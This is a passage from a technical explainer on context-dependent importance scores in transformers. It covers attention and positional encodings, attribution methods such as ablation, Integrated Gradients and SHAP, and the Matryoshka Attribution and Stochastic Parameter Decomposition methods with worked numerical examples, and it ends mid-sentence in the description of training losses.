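# Context-dependent importance scores in transformers: scoring functions that use attention and position

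## What an importance score is and why context matters to it

An importance score is a number that measures how much one token of a text, or one internal part of a neural network, matters for the network's output. Researchers use these scores to explain transformers, the type of network behind present-day language models. The scores help them find the words that decided a classification, trace an error or a bias, or locate the parts of the network that produce a behaviour. The network under study is the target model, and the rule or trained network that produces the scores is the importance function. Feature attribution is the general term for dividing an output among the things that contributed to it.

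A word's importance depends on its neighbours. In "bad film" the word "bad" makes a review negative, while in "not bad" it helps make it mildly positive. Transformers account for this context with attention, which moves information between words, and positional encodings, which supply word order. Some importance functions now contain their own attention and positional encodings, so it helps to first understand how both work in the target model.

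### Tokens, positions, activations and layers

A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in a text has a numbered position. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer, which was built for translation. That model used 512 numbers per token and a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens shared by English and German.

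The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector at every position. The intermediate results are the model's activations. Each layer has two main blocks. The attention block combines information from several positions, and the feed-forward block applies the same formula to each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each block as adding its output to the vector already at that position, so the vector accumulates information from layer to layer. A language model turns the final vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

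### Attention

An attention block consists of several heads that run side by side. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ measures how well the two match. The head turns these matches into weights and takes a weighted average of the values:

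$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The formula for the weights is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and their sum 1. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. A model that writes text from left to right must not use words it has yet to produce, so it sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, and their weights become zero. Models that only classify finished text, such as BERT, don't use the mask.

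Suppose a head whose queries and keys have four entries, so that $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$, processes the phrase "not bad overall". The query at "bad" has a dot product of 4 with the key at "not", 2 with its own key and 6 with the key at "overall". The causal mask removes "overall". Dividing the other two dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ gives 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.73 for "not" and 0.27 for "bad". If the value at "not" is (1, 0) and the value at "bad" is (0, 1), the weighted sum is (0.73, 0.27). The head multiplies this by another matrix and adds the result to the vector at "bad". From this layer on, the activation at "bad" contains information about "not". Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a model's output, although they look like ready-made importance scores.

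### Positional encodings

The dot product of a query and a key does not depend on the positions of the two tokens. Without a causal mask or some added signal, shuffling the words of a sentence would only shuffle the outputs. In *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018) measured the effect of removing position information on English-to-German translation. Their model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, was 12.5 without position information and 25.8 with it. Transformers therefore need a positional encoding, and there are three main designs.

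Absolute encodings give each position its own vector, which the model adds to the token's embedding before the first layer. Vaswani and colleagues computed these vectors from sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths. For position $p$ and vector length $d$, entry $2i$ is $\sin(p/10000^{2i/d})$ and entry $2i+1$ is the cosine of the same angle. They also tried learning the vectors during training and got nearly identical results. Either way, the activation depends on position, so the same word enters the first layer as different vectors at positions 3 and 40.

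Grammar mostly works by distance, however. *Position-aware Self-attention with Relative Positional Encodings for Slot Filling* (2018) gives negation as its example: "not" negates a verb a little to its right, wherever in the text the pair happens to stand. Relative encodings put the distance between two positions directly into the attention score. Shaw and colleagues learned one vector $a_{j-i}$ per distance and added it to the key:

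$$e_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot (k_j + a_{j-i})}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Multiplying this out gives the ordinary score plus a bias that depends on the distance and the query. Simpler versions use one number per distance, regardless of the query. Shaw and colleagues treated all distances beyond a limit as equal. Limits from 2 to 256 positions gave BLEU scores of 25.8 or 25.9, so the choice of limit hardly mattered.

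*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary encodings, which reach a similar result by rotating vectors. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If one pair turns 30 degrees per position, a query at position 5 turns by 150 degrees and a key at position 3 by 90, a difference of 60 degrees. At positions 105 and 103 the difference is again 60. Since a dot product depends only on the lengths of two arrows and the angle between them, position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) points out that the rotation also leaves each vector's length unchanged. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia among the model families that use rotary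 encodings. In these models the embeddings and value vectors receive no position signal, which matters for any importance function that takes them as input.

### What gets a score

An importance score is assigned either to an input token or to an internal part of the model. Token scores can show, for example, which words made a classifier call a review positive. The internal part may be an attention head, a neuron or a piece of a weight matrix, and it is often scored at one particular position, because the same neuron may matter at the fourth token and do nothing at the fifth. Internal parts far outnumber tokens. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model.

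A small invented example will serve for the rest. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these probabilities that a review is positive:

| Words in the text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| (none) | 0.50 |
| film | 0.55 |
| bad | 0.10 |
| bad film | 0.05 |
| not | 0.40 |
| not bad | 0.70 |

### Four sources of scores

The most direct way to get an importance score is ablation, which means removing or weakening a part and measuring how the output changes. Taking "bad" out of "bad film" raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.55, so "bad" contributed −0.50. Taking it out of "not bad" lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.40, so there it contributed +0.30. For an internal part, researchers replace its activation with zeros, an average, or the activation from a different input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and random noise can push a model into states it never reaches in normal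 use, and that other parts sometimes compensate for the missing one, which hides its role. Ablation also takes a lot of compute, because each part needs its own forward pass (a complete run of the model from input to output). Testing every combination of $n$ parts would take $2^n$ passes.

Gradients take much less computation. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a number inside the model changes slightly, and one backward pass computes the gradients for all parts of the model. Kramár and colleagues studied a method that multiplies each gradient by the change an ablation would make, which estimates every part's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate fails where the model's response is curved or flat. For example, when a softmax gives one token nearly all the weight, changing a key slightly has almost no effect, but replacing the key might have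 a large one.

Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, reduces this problem by collecting gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For text the baseline can be an embedding of all zeros. The score of input number $i$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

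where $F$ is the model's output. Consider an output that equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, which would make the input look irrelevant. Along the line from 0 to 2 the gradient averages one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, exactly the amount by which the output rose. This property, that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline, is called completeness. Several mathematical results single out Integrated Gradients as the only method with a certain set of desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each of them fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

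A learned mask gives each part a number between 0 and 1. Each part contributes its own activation times its mask value, plus a replacement activation times one minus the mask value. Training adjusts the masks to preserve the target model's output while a penalty pushes them towards zero, and the parts whose masks stay high count as important. Gradient descent can therefore optimise the ablation of all parts at once. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), the penalty makes training unstable and hard to tune, and earlier methods needed a separate training run for each number of parts to keep.

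The remaining source is a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the target model and whose parameters serve as the explanation. The best known is LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many copies of a text with random words missing, runs the target model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

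SHAP draws on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Here the words are the players. A word's score is the change it makes when it joins a set of other words, averaged over all such sets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ words, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present. In "not bad", adding "bad" to an empty text changes the probability by −0.40 and adding it to "not" changes it by +0.30, so its Shapley value is −0.05. The value for "not" is +0.25, and together they account for the rise from 0.50 to 0.70. Plain deletion gave "bad" a score of +0.30 in the same phrase. The scores differ because deletion only measures the effect of removing the word from the full text, whereas the Shapley value averages the word's effect over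 every partial text. Exact Shapley values for 20 words would need about a million runs of the model, so KernelSHAP works from a sample of the combinations (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025, *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*). Ferrando and colleagues cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can both be unreliable for predicting how a model would behave on changed inputs.

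### Fixed, local and context-dependent scores

Scores from deletion and gradients automatically reflect context, because both methods run the target model on the text in question. An importance function that predicts scores without repeating all that computation reflects only as much context as its design allows.

A fixed score is set once for a whole dataset and stays the same for every input, so it cannot reflect context. Averaging the scores for "bad" in the two phrases above, −0.50 and +0.30, gives a fixed score of −0.10, which wrongly suggests that the word is nearly irrelevant in both.

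A local importance function computes a new score each time, but only from the activation at one position. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a 2025 method for splitting up weight matrices, uses a function of this type to compute causal importance. Whether such a function can give the two uses of "bad" different scores depends on the layer. Before the first attention block of a model with rotary position encodings, the vector for "bad" is identical in both phrases, so the function must return the same score. Absolute encodings make the vectors differ slightly, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) notes, but the difference reflects only the word's position. In deeper layers, attention has already mixed information from "not" into the activation at "bad", so a local function may work well there. But it still has no information about later positions.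 Two tokens with identical value vectors can receive very different attention weights from a later token, and then they differ in importance even though their activations are the same.

A context-dependent importance function uses several positions to score each one. If it has its own attention layer, it can combine "not" and "bad" at any layer of the target model, and a positional encoding lets it distinguish "not bad" from "bad, not". An importance function that works on finished text also doesn't need a causal mask, so the score for "bad" can depend on the words after it as well as those before it.

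### Expressivity, cost and faithfulness

Three criteria help in comparing these methods. One is expressivity, the range of importance patterns that a method can represent. A linear surrogate has one coefficient per word, so it cannot represent that "not" reverses "bad". If the empty text, "bad", "not" and "not bad" are weighted equally, the best linear fit to the classifier's outputs is off by 0.175 on each. More samples would not reduce this error, because it comes from the model's linear form.

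The resources a scoring method uses include passes through the target model, any training of the importance function, and memory. A fixed ranking needs no further computation once it exists. A trained importance function needs a lot of computation up front, then little per text. Attention adds computation because it compares every query with every key. For 1,024 tokens, there are about a million pairs per head, and doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs.

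Faithfulness is agreement between the scores and what happens when someone intervenes on the target model. It needs its own test, because plausible-looking methods often disagree about the same output. Papers on splitting up weight matrices also use the word for the condition that the pieces add up to the original matrix. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) calls that condition parameter-faithfulness. It is separate from the faithfulness of scores, since pieces can add up perfectly and still have misleading scores.

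The standard check for token scores is the deletion test. The tester removes tokens one at a time, from highest score to lowest, until none remain, and records the target model's output for the original prediction at each step. If the scores are faithful, the output falls early and steeply, so the area under the curve is small. In "not bad", a method that ranks "not" first produces the outputs 0.70, 0.10 and 0.50, with an area of 0.35 when the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. A method that ranks "bad" first produces 0.70, 0.40 and 0.50, with an area of 0.50, so the first ranking is more faithful by this test. Arora and colleagues use the reverse procedure for internal parts of the model. They keep the highest-ranked parts, replace the activations of the rest, and measure how much of the original behaviour remains.

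The deletion test has weaknesses that especially matter for context-dependent scores. It checks only the order of the scores, so a method that greatly exaggerates the importance of "not" passes as easily as an accurate one. The ranking is also based on the full text, but the first deletion changes the context. Once "not" is gone, "bad" lowers the output instead of raising it. Finally, a text with half its words missing is unlike anything the model normally processes, so part of any fall in the output may be due to the broken text itself. Comparing the curve with one for a random deletion order helps with this last problem, because random deletions break the text too.

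## Matryoshka Attribution: one fixed ranking for a whole dataset

Matryoshka Attribution, published by Arora and colleagues in September 2026, gives each internal part of a target model a fixed score. The aim is to rank the parts so that, if only ten may keep working normally, the top ten preserve the model's behaviour best and the eleventh is the best part to add next. Because the scores don't depend on the individual text, the method is a good baseline for judging what context adds.

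The training data are pairs of prompts, each with a base prompt and a counterfactual prompt. In one task, the base prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The counterfactual prompt has the same form but a different right answer, for instance because it uses different names. The researcher chooses which parts of the model to score, such as all attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Every part starts with a score of 0.

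### One training step

Each step begins with a random budget $k$, the number of parts that may keep their normal activations. The budget is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to $N-1$, where $N$ is the number of parts. The sigmoid top-k function then turns the scores $s_i$ into masks $m_i$:

$$m_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i m_i = k, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The shift $c_k$ is the one number that makes the masks add up to the budget. Bisection finds it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. *VisionSelector* (2025), a method for discarding image tokens in models that process images and text, uses the same function and halves the interval 64 times.

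Suppose three parts have scores of 2, 0 and −1 and the budget is 1. The shift is about −1.24, and the masks are about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10. With a budget of 2, the shift becomes about 0.64 and the masks rise to about 0.93, 0.66 and 0.41. A larger budget raises every mask but keeps their order, so the sets of top-ranked parts fit inside one another like matryoshka dolls.

Next, the method runs the target model on the counterfactual prompt and stores the activation $h'_i$ of each part. It runs the model again on the base prompt, but now part $i$ passes on

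$$h^*_i = m_i h_i + (1-m_i)h'_i$$

where $h_i$ is what the part computes from its current inputs. Those inputs may already carry the effects of masks in earlier layers. In the example with budget 1, the first part passes on 68% of its normal activation and 32% of its counterfactual one.

The loss measures how well the original behaviour survives. Arora and colleagues mostly used the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of the counterfactual answer. A logit is the raw number that the softmax turns into a probability. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to increase this difference, while the target model's weights stay frozen. Because the budget changes from step to step, a single training run covers all budgets, and the loss needs no penalty for keeping too many parts.

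A nested ranking works well only if the best small sets of parts overlap heavily with the best larger ones, and they seem to. Arora and colleagues trained two older mask methods separately for several set sizes, without requiring nesting. On average, 97% of the parts in a smaller set also appeared in a larger one for the first method, and 90% for the second.

### The link to Integrated Gradients

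Input-times-gradient is the quick estimate that Kramár and colleagues studied. Write it as $g_i = (h_i - h'_i)\,\partial \ell/\partial h^*_i$, where $\ell$ is the loss. It is the rate at which the loss changes as the mask on part $i$ rises. The gradient that updates the scores is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = m_i(1-m_i)\,(g_i - \bar g)$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of all the $g_i$, weighted by $m_i(1-m_i)$. The subtraction comes from the budget: if one mask rises, others must fall. The factor in front is largest for masks near one half, so training concentrates on the parts close to the boundary between keeping and replacing.

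In the three-part example, let $g$ be −1, −3 and 0, so that restoring the second part would help most. The weighted average is −1.55, and the gradients are about 0.12, −0.25 and 0.13. With a step size of 1, the scores move from 2, 0 and −1 to about 1.88, 0.25 and −1.13. The first part's score falls slightly even though the part is useful, because its effect is weaker than the average.

At the first training step all scores are zero, so every mask equals $t = k/N$ and the factor $t(1-t)$ is the same for all parts. The update is then input-times-gradient minus its unweighted average, computed with every part partly replaced. Random budgets spread $t$ along the whole path from the counterfactual run to the base run, and Integrated Gradients also averages gradients along such a path. The expected first update is therefore a version of Integrated Gradients, centred on zero, that gives the point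 $t$ a weight of $6t(1-t)$, which is largest in the middle of the path. Drawing budgets from a log-uniform distribution, which favours small ones, changes the weight to $2(1-t)$.

This result holds for plain gradient descent. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each update by the size of the gradient, so its first step can depend only on the gradient's sign. This affected the ranking when Arora and colleagues scored individual neurons on four arithmetic tasks whose important neurons other researchers had already identified. With Adam's default value for the constant that limits the division, the ranking was no better than chance at identifying those neurons. With a larger value, they ranked near the top.

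After the first step the scores differ, and the method measures each gradient in a model where the low-ranked parts are already mostly replaced. The scores can therefore reflect which parts work well together, which scores from a fixed path cannot.

### The impossibility theorem

A known theorem limits what Integrated Gradients and SHAP can reveal, and Matryoshka Attribution might seem to share the problem because it is so close to Integrated Gradients. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) considers a user who sees a feature's score and wants to know how the output would respond to a change in that feature. The theorem covers methods that are both complete (the scores add up to the output's change from the baseline) and linear (if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score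 it would have if its function were the whole model).

Two models with a single feature illustrate the difficulty. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A outputs $x$. Model B outputs $4x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $3-2x$ after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

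The theorem says that for any test that uses such scores to choose between two behaviours,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the worst-case chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity is the corresponding chance for the second. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so no test based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing. The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood and that the class of models includes certain piecewise linear functions. Moderately large neural networks satisfy the second condition.

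This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained network could be easier to explain. But when Bilodeau and colleagues tested real networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the feature at all. Plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method they tried was about as good as chance.

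Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply to their method. The formal reason is that the method is neither complete nor linear. It isn't complete because adding 5 to every score changes the shift by −5 and leaves the masks unchanged, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. It isn't linear because, with only one part to score, the budget alone determines the mask, so the gradient is zero and the score stays at 0. The other reason is that the method directly optimises the task its user cares about, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended.

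The second reason is much stronger, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. Subtracting the average from a set of Integrated Gradients scores would also break completeness, but it would add no information about the model. Avoiding the theorem therefore doesn't show that the ranking is good, and experiments are needed to test that.

### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for comparing methods of this kind. Its four language models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Not every model can do every task, which leaves 12 model-task combinations for comparing methods. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual partner,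 and a private test set prevents entrants from tuning their methods to the answers.

Let $D(k)$ be the logit difference when the tester keeps only the $k$ highest-ranked parts and replaces the rest completely. The benchmark's measure of faithfulness is

$$f(k) = \frac{D(k)-D(0)}{D(N)-D(0)}$$

so 0 means that the remaining parts recover nothing and 1 means that they match the full model. The main score, CPR, is the area under this curve as the share of parts rises from 0.1% to 100%. Entrants may rank nodes, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, or edges, which are the connections between them. Edges allow much finer selection, because keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing connections.

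Matryoshka Attribution, applied to edges, ranked first on the private test set with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. On the public test set, it also beat every rival that Arora and colleagues tested, for both nodes and edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects worked particularly well in an earlier competition on the same benchmark.

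Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so faithfulness can rise far above 1 at some set sizes and hide failures at others. CPR also measures area on a linear axis, where half the width covers 50% to 100% of the parts and less than 1% covers sizes below the 1% mark. Small sets therefore hardly affect the result, and a random ranking scores about 0.25 just because the curve must reach 1 when all parts are included.

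They therefore added a second measure, Compactness. It is the share of prompts on which the model still ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one, averaged over set sizes on a logarithmic axis. The table gives their averages for nodes over the 12 combinations, on validation data.

| Method | Passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 100–1,000 backward | 0.46 | 0.15 |
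| Integrated Gradients, 30 steps | 3,000–30,000 backward | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Replacing each part separately | 63,000–144,000 forward | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Learned mask with a penalty | 3,000 backward | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka Attribution without learning | 500 backward | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 backward | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Learning clearly improves CPR but makes almost no difference to Compactness. The method also takes little compute for nodes. For edges, it used 5,000 backward passes, while the benchmark's version of Integrated Gradients needed 500 to 5,000, so it scores higher there without reducing compute.

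A set of parts that exactly reproduced the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a score of 5.6 also doesn't indicate a close match. Mueller and colleagues measure closeness with CMD, the area between the curve and the line at 1. That area can't be smaller than the difference between CPR and 1, so rankings with an average CPR of 5.6 must have an average CMD of at least about 4.6, compared with about 0.7 for random rankings. The top-ranked edges therefore exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer several times over, largely because the chosen loss pushed the logit difference as high as possible. When Arora and colleagues trained node scores to match the full model instead, CPR fell from 1.67 to 0.96 on a set of ten tasks, and Compactness stayed at 0.52.

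### What a fixed score can and cannot express

A node's score applies at all token positions, but Arora and colleagues also tested a version that scores each feed-forward neuron separately at each position. They used eight tasks, four on subject-verb agreement and four on arithmetic. This version averaged a CPR of 6.2, against 1.5 for Integrated Gradients, but its average Compactness was slightly lower, at 0.56 against 0.60. Drawing small budgets more often raised its Compactness to about 0.62 but lowered its CPR to 3.9.

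Separate scores per position make sense when all prompts follow one template. If the verb always comes at position 6, a high score for a neuron at position 6 means the neuron matters at the verb. A fixed ranking can then describe how the model performs the whole task, and parts of it may carry over to related tasks. For example, two attention heads in layers 15 and 16 of Llama ranked highly for subtraction, addition and calculations with months.

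Even some templated prompts break this pattern. In the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, the right answer can be any of four options, so a neuron that picks up the correct letter matters at different positions in different prompts. Mueller and colleagues note that the position also shifts with the length of the question. In a separate part of the benchmark, on locating concepts inside a model, they let entrants choose a different position for each prompt.

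Free text has no template. Suppose a neuron reverses the sentiment at the word "not", and half the texts in a dataset are "This film is not bad" and half are "Not a bad film". The neuron matters at position 4 in the first text and at position 1 in the second. If the budget allows only one position, any fixed ranking keeps the wrong one for at least half the texts. More training data would not help, because no single order is right for both.

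Sharing one score across all positions avoids this mismatch but doesn't show where in the text a part matters. It also understates parts that matter rarely. If a part has an effect of 1 on 5% of texts and no effect on the rest, its average effect is 0.05, so it scores lower than a part with an effect of 0.1 on every text, even on the texts where it matters more.

Arora and colleagues propose replacing the fixed scores with a trained function that would compute scores for each example from the model's activations or features of the prompt. They compare it to the causal importance function of Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, but they have not built it. Most of the algorithm could stay the same, since the gradients that now update the scores could pass through them to the function's weights. *VisionSelector* already applies the masking step to scores computed separately for each input. It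 is still an open question how much of the text such a function should use to score a part.

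## Stochastic Parameter Decomposition: importance predicted from one position

Matryoshka Attribution ranks parts that the researcher picks in advance, and each part keeps the same score on every input. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition instead learns how to split the target model's weight matrices into small pieces, while training an importance function that scores the pieces separately for each input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced the method in a June 2025 paper of the same name and tested it on small networks whose workings were largely known.

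Stochastic Parameter Decomposition learns the pieces because neurons and attention heads often don't match individual computations. One neuron may take part in several unrelated computations, so a score for the whole neuron mixes them together. A single computation may also be spread over many neurons.

### Subcomponents

A weight matrix $W$ turns an activation $a$ into $Wa$. The method writes the matrix as a sum of $C$ rank-one matrices, each the outer product of two vectors:

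$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^\top, \qquad Wa \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} (V_c \cdot a)\,U_c$$

These rank-one matrices are the subcomponents. Each subcomponent computes its inner activation, which is the dot product of the activation with $V_c$, and adds $U_c$ multiplied by this value to the output, as the second formula shows.

A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank. For example, a matrix with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) maps three inputs to two outputs. Its rank is 2, so singular value decomposition gives at most two pieces. Three subcomponents, one per column, describe the matrix better if the inputs rarely occur together, because then only one is usually needed at a time. Networks do store more features than they have dimensions in this way, which researchers call superposition.

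### The predecessor

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, had introduced an earlier method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, in January of the same year. Its pieces, called components, each cover every weight in the model. To score component $P_c$ on an input $x$, the method estimates how fast the outputs would change if the component were scaled up or down:

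$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Bigl(\sum_j \frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial \theta_j}\,P_{c,j}\Bigr)^2}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is weight $j$ of the target model, $P_{c,j}$ is the component's share of that weight, and $f_o$ is one of the $d$ outputs. The method keeps the $k$ components with the highest scores in each batch of inputs, removes the others, and trains the kept ones to reproduce the target model's outputs. A second loss trains the components to sum to the original weights, and a third favours low-rank components.

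Ranking components by gradient estimates and training only the top $k$ caused several problems. When the estimates are wrong, the method trains the wrong components. Components outside the top $k$ receive no gradient on that batch, so a mistaken ranking is hard to correct. The researcher also has to know $k$ in advance. If $k$ is larger than the number of computations a batch uses, the method activates surplus components and spreads single computations over several of them. Braun and colleagues often needed extensive tuning to find the right solution.

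Memory was another obstacle. One test model has 100,000 weights in the two decomposed matrices, so 130 full-rank components would take 13 million numbers. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition used 100 subcomponents per matrix, each with 1,050 numbers, for a total of 210,000.

Braun and colleagues supplied the idea behind the new method. If a component plays no role on some input, it should be possible to remove it wholly or partly, together with any combination of other unneeded components, without changing the output. They justify this strict condition with a counterexample. A decomposition could consist of separate expert networks, each good at one task but unrelated to how the target model works, plus one component equal to the target weights minus the sum of all the experts. These components add up to the target model exactly, and one expert is enough for any task, yet the decomposition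 reveals nothing about the model. Removing only half of the leftover component would expose the problem, because the remaining half would spoil the expert's output. The older method tests only one combination per batch, with the top $k$ components fully present and the rest fully absent, whereas the new method trains on many combinations, including some with components partly removed.

### The importance function and its input

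Causal importance is a number $g$ from 0 to 1 that says how far a subcomponent resists ablation on a given input. At 0, any amount of it can go. At 1, all of it must stay. Measuring this directly would take far too many runs of the model, so a small neural network predicts it:

$$g_c(x) = \sigma_H\bigl(\gamma_c(h_c)\bigr), \qquad h_c = V_c \cdot a(x)$$

Each subcomponent has its own network $\gamma_c$ with one hidden layer, which has 16 units in most of the experiments and 128 in the largest. The hard sigmoid $\sigma_H$ replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The activation $a(x)$ is the input to the weight matrix being decomposed, taken from a normal run of the target model.

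The input to $\gamma_c$ is therefore a single number, the subcomponent's own inner activation. With 16 hidden units, the network has 49 trainable weights. Christensen and Smith also describe a version that takes the whole activation vector $a(x)$. For a vector of 1,000 numbers and the same hidden layer, this version would need 16,033 weights, about 15 times as many as the subcomponent has.

The whole-vector version can distinguish activations that the one-number version cannot. Suppose $V_c$ reads only the first of two features. The activations (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.9) then both give an inner activation of 0.5, so the one-number version must return the same importance for both. If the second feature makes the subcomponent unnecessary in a later layer, only the whole-vector version can reflect this. In a transformer, both versions are local importance functions, so neither has information about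 later tokens. Training uses the model's final output, so the function can learn what usually happens downstream, but it scores each subcomponent from the local activation alone.

### Why random masks make importance a lower bound

To test the predictions, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask, a random number between its importance and 1:

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1), \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c U_c V_c^\top$$

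A subcomponent with importance 1 always gets a mask of 1, which leaves it unchanged. One with importance 0.6 gets a mask between 0.6 and 1, and one with importance 0 can get any mask between 0 and 1. The model with the masked matrices $W'$ must still produce the original model's output.

Suppose a model has a single subcomponent and, on some input, its output is $\min(1, 2m)$. The intact model outputs 1, and the output stays at 1 as long as at least half of the subcomponent remains. For an importance $g$ below 0.5, the average squared error over the random masks is

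$$\frac{(1-2g)^3}{6(1-g)}$$

This is 0.167 at $g = 0$, 0.028 at $g = 0.25$ and zero at $g = 0.5$. Raising $g$ beyond 0.5 doesn't reduce it further, but does increase a separate penalty on importance. So $g$ settles near 0.5, the smallest share that must be kept.

A mask fixed at $g$ would not give this guarantee. If the output were $|2m-1|$ instead, masks of 0 and 1 would both produce an output of 1, so the subcomponent would seem removable even though removing half of it changes the output to 0. Random masks between 0 and 1 give an average squared error of one third here, which forces the importance up.

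The same applies to combinations of subcomponents. If two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to an output, removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removed them together would score them as unimportant. With independent random masks, their contributions rarely cancel, and the average squared error is about 4.2 when both importances are 0. Both subcomponents then need high importance, so training favors a decomposition without such a pair.

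Random masks also let subcomponents that seem useless continue to train. A subcomponent with importance 0 still has an average mask of one half, so it affects the output and receives a gradient. If it turns out to be needed, its importance can rise again.

However, the bound is only approximate. In the first example, a penalty of $0.01g$ would lower the best importance from 0.5 to about 0.46. The average squared error there is only 0.00013, but the worst mask in the permitted range gives 0.0055, over 40 times as much. Bushnaq and colleagues found in 2026 that the error under random masks can also be far below the worst case in practice, and they added adversarially chosen masks.

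### The four losses

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance functions together, while the target model stays frozen. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{param}} + \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{min}}$$

The first term enforces parameter-faithfulness:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{param}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(W^l_{ij} - \sum_c U^l_{ic}V^l_{cj}\Bigr)^2$$

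where $N$ is the number of weights and $l$ runs over the $L$ matrices. Without it, training could build a different network that gives the same outputs, and the importance scores would describe that network instead of the target model.

The second term compares the outputs of the masked and original models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} D\bigl(f(x \mid W'^{(s)}),\, f(x \mid W)\bigr)$$

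$S$ is the number of random draws, and one proved sufficient. $D$ measures the difference between outputs, for example by squared error. The third term does the same but masks one matrix at a time:

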